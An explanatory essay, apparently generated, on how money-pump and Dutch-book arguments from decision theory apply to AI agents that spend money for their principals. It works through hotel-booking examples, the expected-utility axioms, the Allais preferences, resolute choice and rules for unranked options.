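# Protecting AI agents' decisions from money pumps and manipulated inputs

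## What it means for an agent's choices to be exploited

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf, which can include spending money. An agent may book travel, buy supplies, trade, bet or bargain over a price. The person or firm it acts for, called its principal, bears any losses. A counterparty is anyone who makes the agent an offer or supplies its inputs, and some counterparties gain when the agent chooses badly.

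A counterparty can exploit an agent's choices in two ways. It can find inconsistencies in what the agent wants or believes, and use them to sell it a series of deals that each look acceptable but together cost it money. Or it can control what the agent sees, such as by giving it false information. Philosophers and economists have studied the first way since the 1920s, under the names "Dutch book" and (later) "money pump". They mostly had people in mind, but the reasoning applies to any system with something like preferences and a decision procedure (a rule that turns offers, beliefs and past results into a choice).

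### Preferences and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference and indifference using one relation, "at least as good as". An agent prefers A to B if it holds A at least as good as B and doesn't hold B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it holds each at least as good as the other. If it holds neither at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap.

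Indifference and a gap, where the agent doesn't rank two options, look the same in a single choice because the agent might pick either option. Making one option slightly worse distinguishes them. Suppose a travel-booking agent is indifferent between a quiet hotel and a central one. If the quiet hotel's price rises by a dollar, the agent will prefer the central one. If the agent instead has a gap between the hotels, it will still prefer neither after the increase. Many economists treat preferences as nothing more than dispositions to choose, and on that view an agent that always picks something automatically ranks every pair. To find a gap, a tester has to vary the prices slightly and observe the pattern of choices.

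Most real options are uncertain, so the theory works with lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Give every outcome $O_k$ a number $u(O_k)$, its utility. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities $p_k$:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

An agent's utilities come from its own preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

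In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this formula. They used four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other, so no pair is unranked.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
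- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into two options does not reverse their order.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage proved a similar result in 1954 for agents that have to supply their own. An agent is coherent if its choices maximize expected utility under a single set of probabilities.

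Coherence alone guarantees little about how an agent behaves. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that ranks exactly that history above all others. So a coherent agent need not be useful, or loyal to its principal. The condition rules out nothing until somebody settles what counts as the same outcome. For example, if "hotel A" and "hotel A, after a morning of swaps" count as different outcomes, an agent can pay to get back to where it started and still pass as coherent, even if its principal cares only about the room and the money and so sees no difference between the two.

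### A money pump in three trades

A booking agent might follow a rule that seems sensible. It chooses whichever of two hotels has the better guest rating, unless that hotel costs over 30 dollars more, in which case it chooses the cheaper one. The agent needs a room for one night, and the guest pays the room rate on arrival.

| Hotel | Guest rating | Room rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 150 dollars |
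| B | 8.5 | 130 dollars |
| C | 8.0 | 110 dollars |

The rule ranks A above B because A has the better rating and costs only 20 dollars more. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But A costs 40 dollars more than C, so the rule ranks C above A. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity.

The agent holds a booking at A. A broker offers to swap it for C for a fee of 1 dollar. C saves 39 dollars after the fee, so the agent accepts. The broker then offers to swap C for B, again for a dollar. B costs 21 dollars more including the fee but has a better rating, so the agent accepts. The broker then offers to swap B for A, which again costs 21 dollars more including the fee and has a better rating, and the agent accepts. It now holds the booking it started with and is 3 dollars poorer. The broker has given up nothing and can offer C again.

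Gustafsson opens with a cycle that has the same structure, in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts. The professor cares more about academic rank than a salary difference of 500 dollars, but not more than a difference of 1,000. The dean charges 20 dollars for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has paid 60 dollars to return to the first contract. The argument goes back at least to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955).

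The pump works only if the agent will pay something for an option it prefers. This is hard to deny, because an agent that really prefers C to A prefers it by some margin, and the fee can be smaller than that margin. The agent must also judge each swap by itself. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that all such schemes have this in common. An agent that considered the three swaps together would see that it was buying back its own booking, and would decline. Looking ahead also defeats this sequence of offers, though other sequences can exploit agents that look ahead.

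Rabinowicz concludes that the axioms are safeguards for agents that decide piecemeal. Most purchasing software fits this description fairly well, because its offers arrive over weeks from different sellers and nobody can present them all together in advance.

A capable AI system may still have cyclic preferences. AI Impacts points out that for the risk of loss alone to change a system, the system would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it worthwhile, want to fix it, and be able to alter its own preferences. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a given model has cycles rather than infer the answer from its capability.

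### A Dutch book on the weather

Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in the same way. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, although the two should add up to 1. A program that estimates each probability separately, without checking that they are consistent, could easily make this mistake.

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. It will also sell either ticket at that price. If a counterparty sells it both tickets for 1.20 dollars, exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. With tickets that pay 1,000 dollars, it would lose 200 dollars. The agent can also be exploited if its probabilities are too low. If it assigned 0.4 to each outcome, the counterparty could buy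 both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect 1 dollar.

Rabinowicz gives the general form. Take two events A and B that cannot both happen, and suppose the agent's probability for "A or B" is lower than the sum of its probabilities for each. The counterparty sells it a bet on A and a bet on B, each paying $S$, and buys from it a bet on "A or B" that also pays $S$. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the agent loses the difference in prices:

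$$\big(P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ or } B)\big)\, S$$

If A is rain and B is no rain, "A or B" is certain, and this comes to $(0.6 + 0.6 - 1)\,S = 0.2\,S$. If the inequality is reversed, the counterparty takes the opposite side of each bet.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the result that grew out of it. If an agent's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. If the bets are suitably restricted, for example to a finite number, the converse also holds, and prices that satisfy the axioms allow no such set. Without the converse, there would be little point in satisfying the axioms, because an agent that did so might be just as exposed.

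An agent can avoid these losses by refusing the bets, but that is a poor defence for a program whose job is to trade. The most exposed agent is one that must post prices and let the other side choose whether to buy or sell, roughly as an automated market maker does. If its prices are inconsistent, a counterparty seeking the largest profit can bankrupt it.

Each rain ticket on its own was fair by the agent's probabilities ($0.6 \times 1 - 0.60 = 0$), but together they produced a sure loss, which is a loss in every possible outcome. An expected loss is weaker, because it is only a loss on average, according to some set of probabilities, and the agent may still win a given bet. Suppose the agent corrects its probabilities to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, but it rains on only three in ten such days. The agent then pays 60 cents for rain tickets that return 30 cents on average. This is not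 a Dutch book, since the agent sometimes wins, and by its own probabilities its expected loss is zero. A counterparty with a better forecast still makes 30 cents a ticket on average.

An agent that turns down a free upgrade ends no poorer than it began, but it could have had more, and its principal will mind. If the upgrade was better by the agent's own standards whatever happened, the agent has also made what theorists call a dominated choice. Gustafsson has a good reason for distinguishing passed-up gains from exploitation. Suppose a counterparty offers larger and larger sums in an endless series. The agent may stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must hand everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, one more step would have earned it more. An agent that reasonably prefers more money to less is therefore bound to pass something up, so no agent can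 always meet the standard "never pass up a sure gain". By contrast, Gustafsson argues that a coherent agent with foresight can always avoid paying for something it could have kept for free.

### Losing without being inconsistent

Everything the broker told the booking agent was true, including the rates and ratings, and the agent knew about every fee before it paid. A money pump needs no false information, because the agent's inconsistent preferences are enough to make it lose money. Philosophers deliberately build this into the argument. Rabinowicz, for example, requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent, since even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more.

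Deception works even on fully consistent agents. Suppose a seller offers such an agent a ring for 900 dollars, says it is worth 1,000, and provides a matching appraisal. The agent buys the ring, which is actually worth 10 dollars, and its principal is 890 dollars worse off.

By the axioms, the agent did nothing wrong. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the appraisal being correct, and suppose it knows that the ring is worth 10 dollars otherwise. If it simply wants the most money on average, it should buy whenever

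$$1000\,p + 10\,(1-p) > 900$$

which holds for any $p$ above about 0.9. An agent that has mostly met honest appraisals could reasonably be there. If it made a mistake, the mistake was in how far it trusted a document that came from the seller, and no axiom about preferences has anything to say on that.

The two failures need different repairs. A booking rule without cycles stops the broker but would not have reduced the loss on the ring. An independent appraisal would have saved 890 dollars on the ring, but fact-checking doesn't help an agent whose choices form a cycle even when its facts are true. A rough test for which problem an agent has is to rerun the deal after telling the agent everything the counterparty knows. The ring sale then falls through, while the booking agent still pays its 3 dollars as long as it judges each swap by itself.

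Some cases fall between the two. A counterparty can say only true things and still change the agent's choice by how it says them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that anyone open to a Dutch book is logically confused, because they consider the same arrangement acceptable as separate bets but bad as a single package. Rabinowicz doesn't think this has to be confusion, since the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts (a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives). He may be right about people, but it hardly matters for the principal. If the agent's choice depends on how the options are presented, whoever presents them can control that choice.

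### What the other party may control

A counterparty can act on an agent at four points, and someone who builds or vets the agent deals with them at different steps.

| What the counterparty controls | In the hotel case | Steps that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which offers it makes, and when | A swap to C, then B, then A | Choosing conditions on preferences; choosing a rule for unranked options; testing choices for cycles and probabilities for sure-loss bets; protecting a coherent agent from offers designed around it |
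| How it describes them | C at the top of the list, or next to a hotel nobody would book | Testing for menu effects; testing how presentation changes what the agent buys |
| The evidence | Invented guest ratings | Protecting a coherent agent; trials against counterparties who adapt for profit |
| The feedback | False reports of how earlier stays went | Choosing rules for learning from partial or corrupted feedback, and against an opponent who plans around the learning |

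False feedback can affect more decisions than false evidence. An invented rating spoils one booking, but an agent that learns from results will carry a false report about last month's stay into every later choice of the same kind, long after the counterparty has gone. Feedback can also mislead even when it is true. The agent learns how the guest liked the hotel it booked, but nothing about the ones it declined. A patient seller can also give honest value on small orders until the agent learns to send it the large ones. This seller uses offers and feedback together, so an agent that passes a separate test for each kind of manipulation still needs to be tested against opponents that can combine them.

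## Choosing conditions on preferences that stop money pumps

A builder who wants an agent that nobody can money-pump could require it to satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson looks at each axiom in turn for a series of offers that would make an agent violating it pay for something it could have kept for free. He finds such a series for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

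In all his pumps, the agent knows every offer in advance. At each offer, it compares only the options still open and ignores those it has already turned down. He counts a set of preferences as defective if it forces a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely.

### How foresight stops the basic pump

In the hotel example, a room costs 150 dollars at A, 130 at B and 110 at C. A has the best rating, followed by B and then C, and the agent chooses the better-rated of two hotels unless it costs over 30 dollars more. The agent judged each swap separately and paid a dollar each time to switch from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

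An agent that knows the schedule can instead work backwards from the last offer, a method known as backward induction:

- At the third offer, the agent would hold B. It would accept A, which costs 21 dollars more with the fee and has the better rating.
- At the second offer, it would hold C. Accepting B would lead on to A, for a total of 153 dollars, against 111 for stopping at C. The difference is over 30 dollars, so it would decline.
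- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C for 111 dollars and declining leaves it with A for 150. It accepts.

The agent pays one fee and gets a hotel it prefers to the one it had. The money pump has failed, even though the agent's preferences are still cyclic.

Rabinowicz worked out how foresight stops the basic pump, and later found a pump that works despite foresight. It uses a persistent exploiter, who makes three offers in all and repeats an offer in the next round if the agent declines it. In the last round the agent accepts whatever swap is on offer, because each one leads to a hotel it prefers. Working backward from there, the agent sees that accepting in the first round leads to A with 3 dollars in fees, and declining leads to B with 2 dollars in fees. It prefers the first outcome, so it makes all three swaps, knowing where they lead.

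A weak point of this version is that the agent has to predict what it would do at offers it could reach only by making a mistake. An agent that had made such a mistake might reasonably stop trusting itself to choose well, and if it predicts different choices, the pump can fail.

### A pump that works despite foresight

Gustafsson therefore relies on a pump that he and Rabinowicz published in 2020, which asks for the payment at the start. With the hotels, it looks like this:

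```
Offer 1: pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the offers?
├─ accept  → A for 151 dollars   (the agent does this)
└─ decline
   Offer 2: swap A for B, no fee?
   ├─ accept  → B for 130 dollars   (it would do this)
   └─ decline
      Offer 3: swap A for C, no fee?
      ├─ accept  → C for 110 dollars   (it would do this)
      └─ decline → A for 150 dollars
```

At offer 3 the agent would take C, which saves 40 dollars. At offer 2 the real choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. So at offer 1 the real choice is between A for 151 dollars and B for 130, and the agent pays the extra dollar to keep A. It could have kept A without paying that dollar by declining all three offers.

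The agent accepts the first offer and nothing follows, so the argument needs to assume very little about how rationally it would choose later. Suppose the agent could reach offer 3 without making a mistake. It would then take C, which means that declining B at offer 2 was a mistake. So it can't reach offer 3 without making a mistake. By the same reasoning, it can't reach offer 2 without making a mistake either, so the only choice left is to pay at the first offer.

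The loss needn't be small. A broker can put more offers in front of these, as follows. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | What the agent gets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep A for a payment of 39 dollars | A | 189 dollars |
| 2. Swap to B for a fee of 29 dollars | B | 159 dollars |
| 3. Swap to C for a fee of 19 dollars | C | 129 dollars |
| 4. Keep A for a payment of 10 dollars | A | 160 dollars |
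| 5. Swap to B for free | B | 130 dollars |
| 6. Swap to C for free | C | 110 dollars |
| Decline everything | A | 150 dollars |

By its rule, the agent prefers each row to the one directly below it. It would rather accept the present offer than whatever it expects to accept next, so it pays 39 dollars straight away. Each further round of three offers adds 29 dollars. In Gustafsson's version, the agent pays over a million dollars.

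The agent can't make its later self decline B and C, so paying a dollar is the best it can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cycle prevents the agent from trusting itself to keep A.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a different defence, called self-regulation, in 2017. Where possible, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full list of plans. It therefore refuses to make the first payment, since it would never have picked "A minus a dollar" from a list that included A. Ahmed added that such an agent isn't exploited even if it counts as irrational. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but builders care most about preventing exploitation.

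Gustafsson describes another pump for agents of this kind. Suppose the agent holds a voucher that will turn into a booking at hotel A, B or C, with equal chances. After the draw, the broker will offer a swap for 2 dollars: C if the agent drew A, A if it drew B, and B if it drew C. The agent would accept in every case, which would leave it with the same chances of each hotel and 2 dollars less. So when the broker offers before the draw to cancel the swaps for 1 dollar, the agent pays. Self-regulation can't help, because paying and refusing both lead to something the agent wouldn't have picked from the full list of options.

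### Ties and transitivity

Banning cycles isn't enough to make preferences transitive. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be unable to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but prefer three lumps to one. These preferences contain two ties and no cycle.

Gustafsson uses small costs to turn such ties into a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. Let A− be A minus a small sum of money. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it still prefers A− to B. But the cost breaks the tie with C, so it prefers C to A−. The agent therefore prefers B to C, C to A−, and A− to B, and the upfront pump works on it.

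The argument assumes that a small cost always breaks a tie. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain so when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that a tie of this kind behaves like an unranked pair, and so exposes the agent to the pump for incomplete preferences. He also gives an argument that doesn't need ties to break. Take three gambles, each of which pays out according to which of three events happens:

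| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Suppose the agent prefers A to B and considers B at least as good as C and C at least as good as A. Then the first gamble is at least as good as the second in every event and better in event 1. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. So if the agent prefers gambles that are never worse and sometimes better, its preferences over the gambles form a strict cycle, even if it had ties among the hotels.

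### Independence and the Allais preferences

Many people prefer a sure 1 million dollars to a 10/11 chance of 5 million, but prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Both choices can seem reasonable. In the first, the gamble risks a guaranteed million. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. If the agent prefers the sure million, then

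$$u(1) > \tfrac{10}{11}\,u(5) + \tfrac{1}{11}\,u(0)$$

where the numbers in brackets are in millions. Multiplying both sides by 0.11 and adding $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0)$$

so the agent should also prefer the 11% chance of 1 million. It violates independence, because mixing both options with the same 89% chance of nothing reverses its preference. The example is a variant of one that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

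A broker can exploit this agent by running the lottery in two stages. The first draw has an 11% chance of success, and if it fails, the agent gets nothing. If it succeeds, the agent gets either 1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of 5 million, depending on its ticket. The 5 million ticket has a 10% chance of winning overall, because $0.11 \times 10/11 = 0.10$.

Suppose the agent holds the ticket for 1 million. Before the draw, the broker offers to swap it for the ticket for 5 million if the agent pays 1,000 dollars. The agent prefers a 10% chance of 5 million, so it pays. If the draw succeeds, the agent can choose between a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a sure million. It now prefers the sure million, so it pays another 1,000 dollars to switch back. Compared with never trading, the agent loses 1,000 dollars if the draw fails and 2,000 dollars if it succeeds.

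An agent with foresight avoids this loss. It keeps its ticket because it can predict that it would switch back, so the first fee would buy only the chance it already has.

But Gustafsson's independence pump uses a different order of offers and depends on the agent's foresight. The agent now starts with the ticket for 5 million. The broker announces that if the draw succeeds, it will offer to swap the ticket for a sure million, free of charge. The agent knows it would accept, so keeping the ticket amounts to an 11% chance of 1 million, which it likes less than a 10% chance of 5 million. The broker will promise not to make the offer in exchange for 1,000 dollars. The agent pays, and whatever happens, it ends up 1,000 dollars poorer than if it had kept its ticket and declined the swap. An agent without foresight would have refused to pay, because it already held the ticket.

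The philosopher Johanna Thoma objected in 2020 that an argument like this uses two standards. The first, used to predict that the agent will take the sure million, is that an agent should serve its preferences at the time of each choice. The second, used to conclude that the agent did badly, is that it should be judged by the plans open to it at the start. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for an agent that maximizes expected utility, so a conflict is a sign that something is wrong with the preferences. A principal has a further reason to apply the second standard, because it bears the loss even if each step looked sensible.

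In Allais's original example, the first choice is between a sure million and a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is the same as above. An agent can have these preferences without preferring a sure million to a 10/11 chance of 5 million, so the independence pump may not apply. Gustafsson covers this case by adding a coin toss. On heads the agent gets the 11% chance of 1 million, and on tails it gets the three-outcome lottery. After the toss, the broker offers to swap what the agent got for the option it prefers, for a fee. The agent would accept in either case, but the swaps don't change its overall odds before the toss, which are a 50% chance of 1 million, a 5% chance of 5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. It therefore pays a smaller fee in advance to prevent the swaps.

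### Continuity has no true pump

An agent violates continuity if it treats some outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. In Gustafsson's example, a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. A purchasing agent would do the same if it were instructed to avoid late delivery at any price.

An agent that treats some outcome as infinitely bad will pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of it, and the same dollar to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. An exploiter can make the risk as small as it likes, so it gives up almost nothing in exchange for the dollar. An agent that treats some outcome as infinitely good will likewise pay a fixed sum for any chance of it, however small.

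The agent gets something for its money, however small, so this isn't a sure loss. Gustafsson accepts that the principle behind the argument may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free. He also cites a rule that violates continuity but can't lead an agent into a sure loss, and that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. A builder who wants continuity therefore needs a reason other than preventing sure losses, such as how the agent handles extreme stakes.

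The arguments build on one another, so a builder can't always keep one condition while dropping the others.

| Condition | What the argument needs besides the ground rules |
|---|---|
| No cycles | The agent will pay some small sum for any option it prefers |
| Transitivity | The same; completeness; and either that small costs break ties or that the agent prefers gambles that are never worse and sometimes better |
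| Independence, for reversals such as the Allais case above | The same as for cycles |
| Independence, in the stronger form that expected utility needs | The same; completeness; transitivity; and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse |
| Continuity | The other three axioms; the agent will pay some small sum for any option it prefers or to avoid one it likes less; and that paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability is a defect |

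Completeness appears in three of the five rows. If a builder lets an agent leave some pairs of options unranked, the arguments against cycles and reversals still hold, but the other three need to be rechecked.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another way to avoid money pumps, called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when it would otherwise choose differently. Faced with the upfront pump, it plans to decline every offer, follows that plan, and keeps hotel A for free. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice could work and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

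On the simplest account, the agent follows its plan against its own preferences, so at the last offer it keeps A even though it prefers C. Gustafsson objects that if the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, it is choosing what it considers worse. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such choices by arguing that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies at the last offer, because the alternative to keeping A is now hotel C. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen's own defence instead treats the plan as a compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves that benefits them all.

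Perhaps adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants C. Gustafsson takes this as a concession that the agent's cyclic preferences were the problem, since it has to give them up to be safe. Or perhaps adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. The agent then has an option that the original decision tree didn't include, which may have a price. If the price is high enough, the agent is back in the original problem.

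On a subtler account, the agent cares about keeping its plans, or about not being pumped. It might then prefer B to paying a dollar for A when it could have had A for free, even though it otherwise prefers A minus a dollar to B. In some versions this is a preference about one's preferences, but Gustafsson argues that it is an ordinary preference. He considers it irrational because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. The economist Mark Machina offered a counterexample in which a mother with one treat tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets it. After the toss she wants to honour the result, so what could have happened seems to matter to her. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that a fair result and an unfair one are different outcomes.

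Under the remaining, more modest account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to leave it. This doesn't stop the upfront pump, where the agent does prefer to leave, but it does keep the agent to its plan when it doesn't rank the options.

These objections show that resolute choice is a poor defence of cyclic preferences as rational. They matter less to a builder who only wants to stop the losses, since a program can follow a rule whether or not doing so is rational. Suppose the builder forbids the booking agent to pay for a booking it already holds. The agent refuses the first offer in the upfront pump, then swaps to B for free. It has lost no money, but it now holds a hotel it ranks below A, its original booking. To keep A, it would need a plan that covers all three offers. A plan made before the offers arrive can also block a later swap that the principal would have wanted.

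### Offers that never end

Some critics say money-pump arguments prove too much, because the endless series of growing sums mentioned earlier, with its fee for accepting every offer, seems to trap even a coherent agent. Accepting looks right at every step, and the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that an agent that cannot commit itself in advance must accept every offer.

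Gustafsson uses a proof by contradiction because there is no last offer, where backward induction would usually start. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, the agent would foresee that accepting leads to paying the fee, while declining lets it keep what it has. It should therefore decline, which contradicts the assumption.

This leaves open when the agent should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests walking away at the start, because the agent would find any later stopping point arbitrary when it got there and would want to go on. He also considers stopping at random. If the agent declines each offer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is certain to stop eventually, and on average it accepts 999 offers first. This works only if the agent follows the result of each draw and doesn't draw again. Software can stick to a rule like this more easily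 than people can, so a fixed limit on the number of trades also works in a program, even if the number is arbitrary.

### Separate decisions and competing exploiters

Rabinowicz argues that an agent can be exploited only if it makes its decisions piecemeal. This also holds for agents with foresight, because an agent can predict its later choices accurately without being able to make them now. He shows the same pattern in beliefs that change over time, with an example from the philosopher David Christensen.

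Suppose an agent suspects that tomorrow it will underestimate the chance that a supplier delivers on time. It gives a probability of 1/5 to its own estimate being 1/2 or lower tomorrow, and thinks that in that case the true chance will be 3/4. A bookie sells it two bets today:

- for 1 dollar, a bet that pays 5 dollars if tomorrow's estimate is that low;
- for 15 dollars, a bet that pays 20 dollars if the supplier delivers on time, with a refund if the estimate isn't that low.

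Both bets are fair by the agent's probabilities today. If the estimate turns out low, the bookie buys back the delivery bet for 10 dollars, which the agent will then consider a fair price. The agent gains 4 dollars on the first bet and loses 5 on the delivery bet. If the estimate isn't low, the agent gets its refund on the delivery bet and loses the 1 dollar it paid for the first bet, so it loses 1 dollar either way.

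Refusing today's bets doesn't help if the bookie will make tomorrow's offer anyway. Brian Skyrms showed that the bookie can add a small bonus, say 10 cents, to each bet. Accepting today's bets then leaves the agent 20 cents better off whatever it does tomorrow. So it accepts them, and still loses at least 70 cents overall. Deciding on all three bets together would solve the problem, but that is much harder when the offers come at different times. Rabinowicz therefore considers arguments about sequences of offers stronger than arguments about bets made all at once.

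Competition might also protect an inconsistent agent. Nathalie Etchart suggested in 2002 that if anyone can enter the market, rival exploiters will bid the price down. Gustafsson replies that this reduces each exploiter's profit, but the agents they exploit still lose their money. If competition cut the broker's fee from a dollar to 5 cents, a full round of swaps would cost the booking agent 15 cents instead of 3 dollars, but software could complete the twenty rounds needed to lose 3 dollars in seconds. Fees also fall only if a rival can make the same offers, and no rival can do that if one broker controls the only free rooms at all three hotels.

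### From exploitability to a prediction about advanced AI

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that this kind of reasoning could predict how advanced AI systems will behave, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea. In simple form, their argument is that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited, which makes it less competent. Developers under market pressure, and eventually AI systems themselves, will work hard to make advanced systems competent, so these systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximize expected utility.

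The first step fails for continuity, since an agent can violate that axiom alone without facing a sure loss. Theorists can drop continuity and still have a formal model, though it will be looser and predict less. They can also keep it as a simplifying assumption, as long as they don't claim that agents must satisfy it to avoid exploitation.

The largest gap is between being exploitable in some possible situation and being likely to be exploited. Gustafsson deliberately sets likelihood aside because he holds that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to meet. That makes sense for a theory of rationality, but a prediction about real systems depends on that likelihood. To pump a system, someone has to know its preferences well enough to design the offers, want to exploit those preferences, and control the things it prefers.

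Majority voting can expose a company board to money pumps. Suppose one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, the board prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many boards keep voting by majority despite strong competitive pressure, so either few people exploit these cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Removing cycles takes effort that could go into improving forecasts or spotting fraud. Calculating expected utility over finely described possibilities is computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate it. An AI system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave a cycle alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the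 original system considers a waste of money.

Even if advanced systems maximized expected utility, useful predictions about them would also require evidence about their goals, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

These objections still allow a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent should push systems towards consistency mostly in the kinds of trade where someone is likely to exploit them. The likelihood of exploitation also matters for an agent that a firm wants to deploy today. If the booking agent's rule is public and it deals every day with a broker that has rooms at all three hotels, the broker can run the pump. But the same cycle may never cost the agent's principal anything if the agent makes only one purchase a year, from sealed bids.

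## Choosing a rule for options the agent does not rank

A builder may have good reason to leave some options unranked. If the principal never said how much a quiet room is worth compared with a shorter walk, any exchange rate the builder chooses will be a guess. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in the 1960s that completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. But a broker could use gaps in the ranking to exploit the agent.

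Suppose a booking agent holds a room at a quiet hotel, A, for 150 dollars. It doesn't rank this room against one at a central hotel, B, and a small change in price doesn't settle the matter. So it doesn't rank B against A− either, where A− is the same room at A for 160 dollars. It does prefer A to A−. A broker makes two offers:

```
Offer 1: swap A for B?
├─ decline → A
└─ accept
   Offer 2: swap B for A−?
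   ├─ decline → B
   └─ accept → A−
```

The agent's preferences allow both swaps, and if it makes both, it has paid 10 dollars for the room it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

The agent can avoid a loss here by declining either offer, which would not go against its preferences. But if it tosses a fair coin whenever it doesn't rank the options, it will make both swaps a quarter of the time and lose $2.50 on average. The broker can then offer a slightly worse B, a still worse A, and so on. If each offer costs only $10 more than the last and the gap stays as wide as before, the total loss has no limit.

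### Never going below an option already declined

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes fixing this with a rule that the agent never takes an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, so it can't then swap B for A−. The rule still leaves the agent free to choose either A or B at the start.

A rule like this would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent take an option it liked less than another one still open. Thornley shows that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Such an agent moves on to a later offer only if something there is no worse than what it is declining. Suppose the rule blocked an option Y at the later offer and left only X, which the agent likes less. The rule blocks Y only because Y is worse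 than something the agent declined, so by transitivity X is worse than that declined option too. Everything at the later offer would then be worse than something the agent declined, so the agent would not have moved on to it.

The proof fails if the offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, hotel B unexpectedly closes, and the only rooms left are at A for 160 or 170 dollars. The rule forbids both, so a program needs a fallback, such as taking the best remaining option. Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's ignorance, not on its preferences, but the principal still loses the money.

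Thornley's rule violates Gustafsson's principle that an agent ignores the options it has already turned down. Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs is weaker here than for cyclic preferences, because Thornley's agent uses the past only to choose between options it doesn't rank. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to give a rational account of the sunk cost effect and of people's attachment to the status quo.

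### Whether any theorem requires completeness

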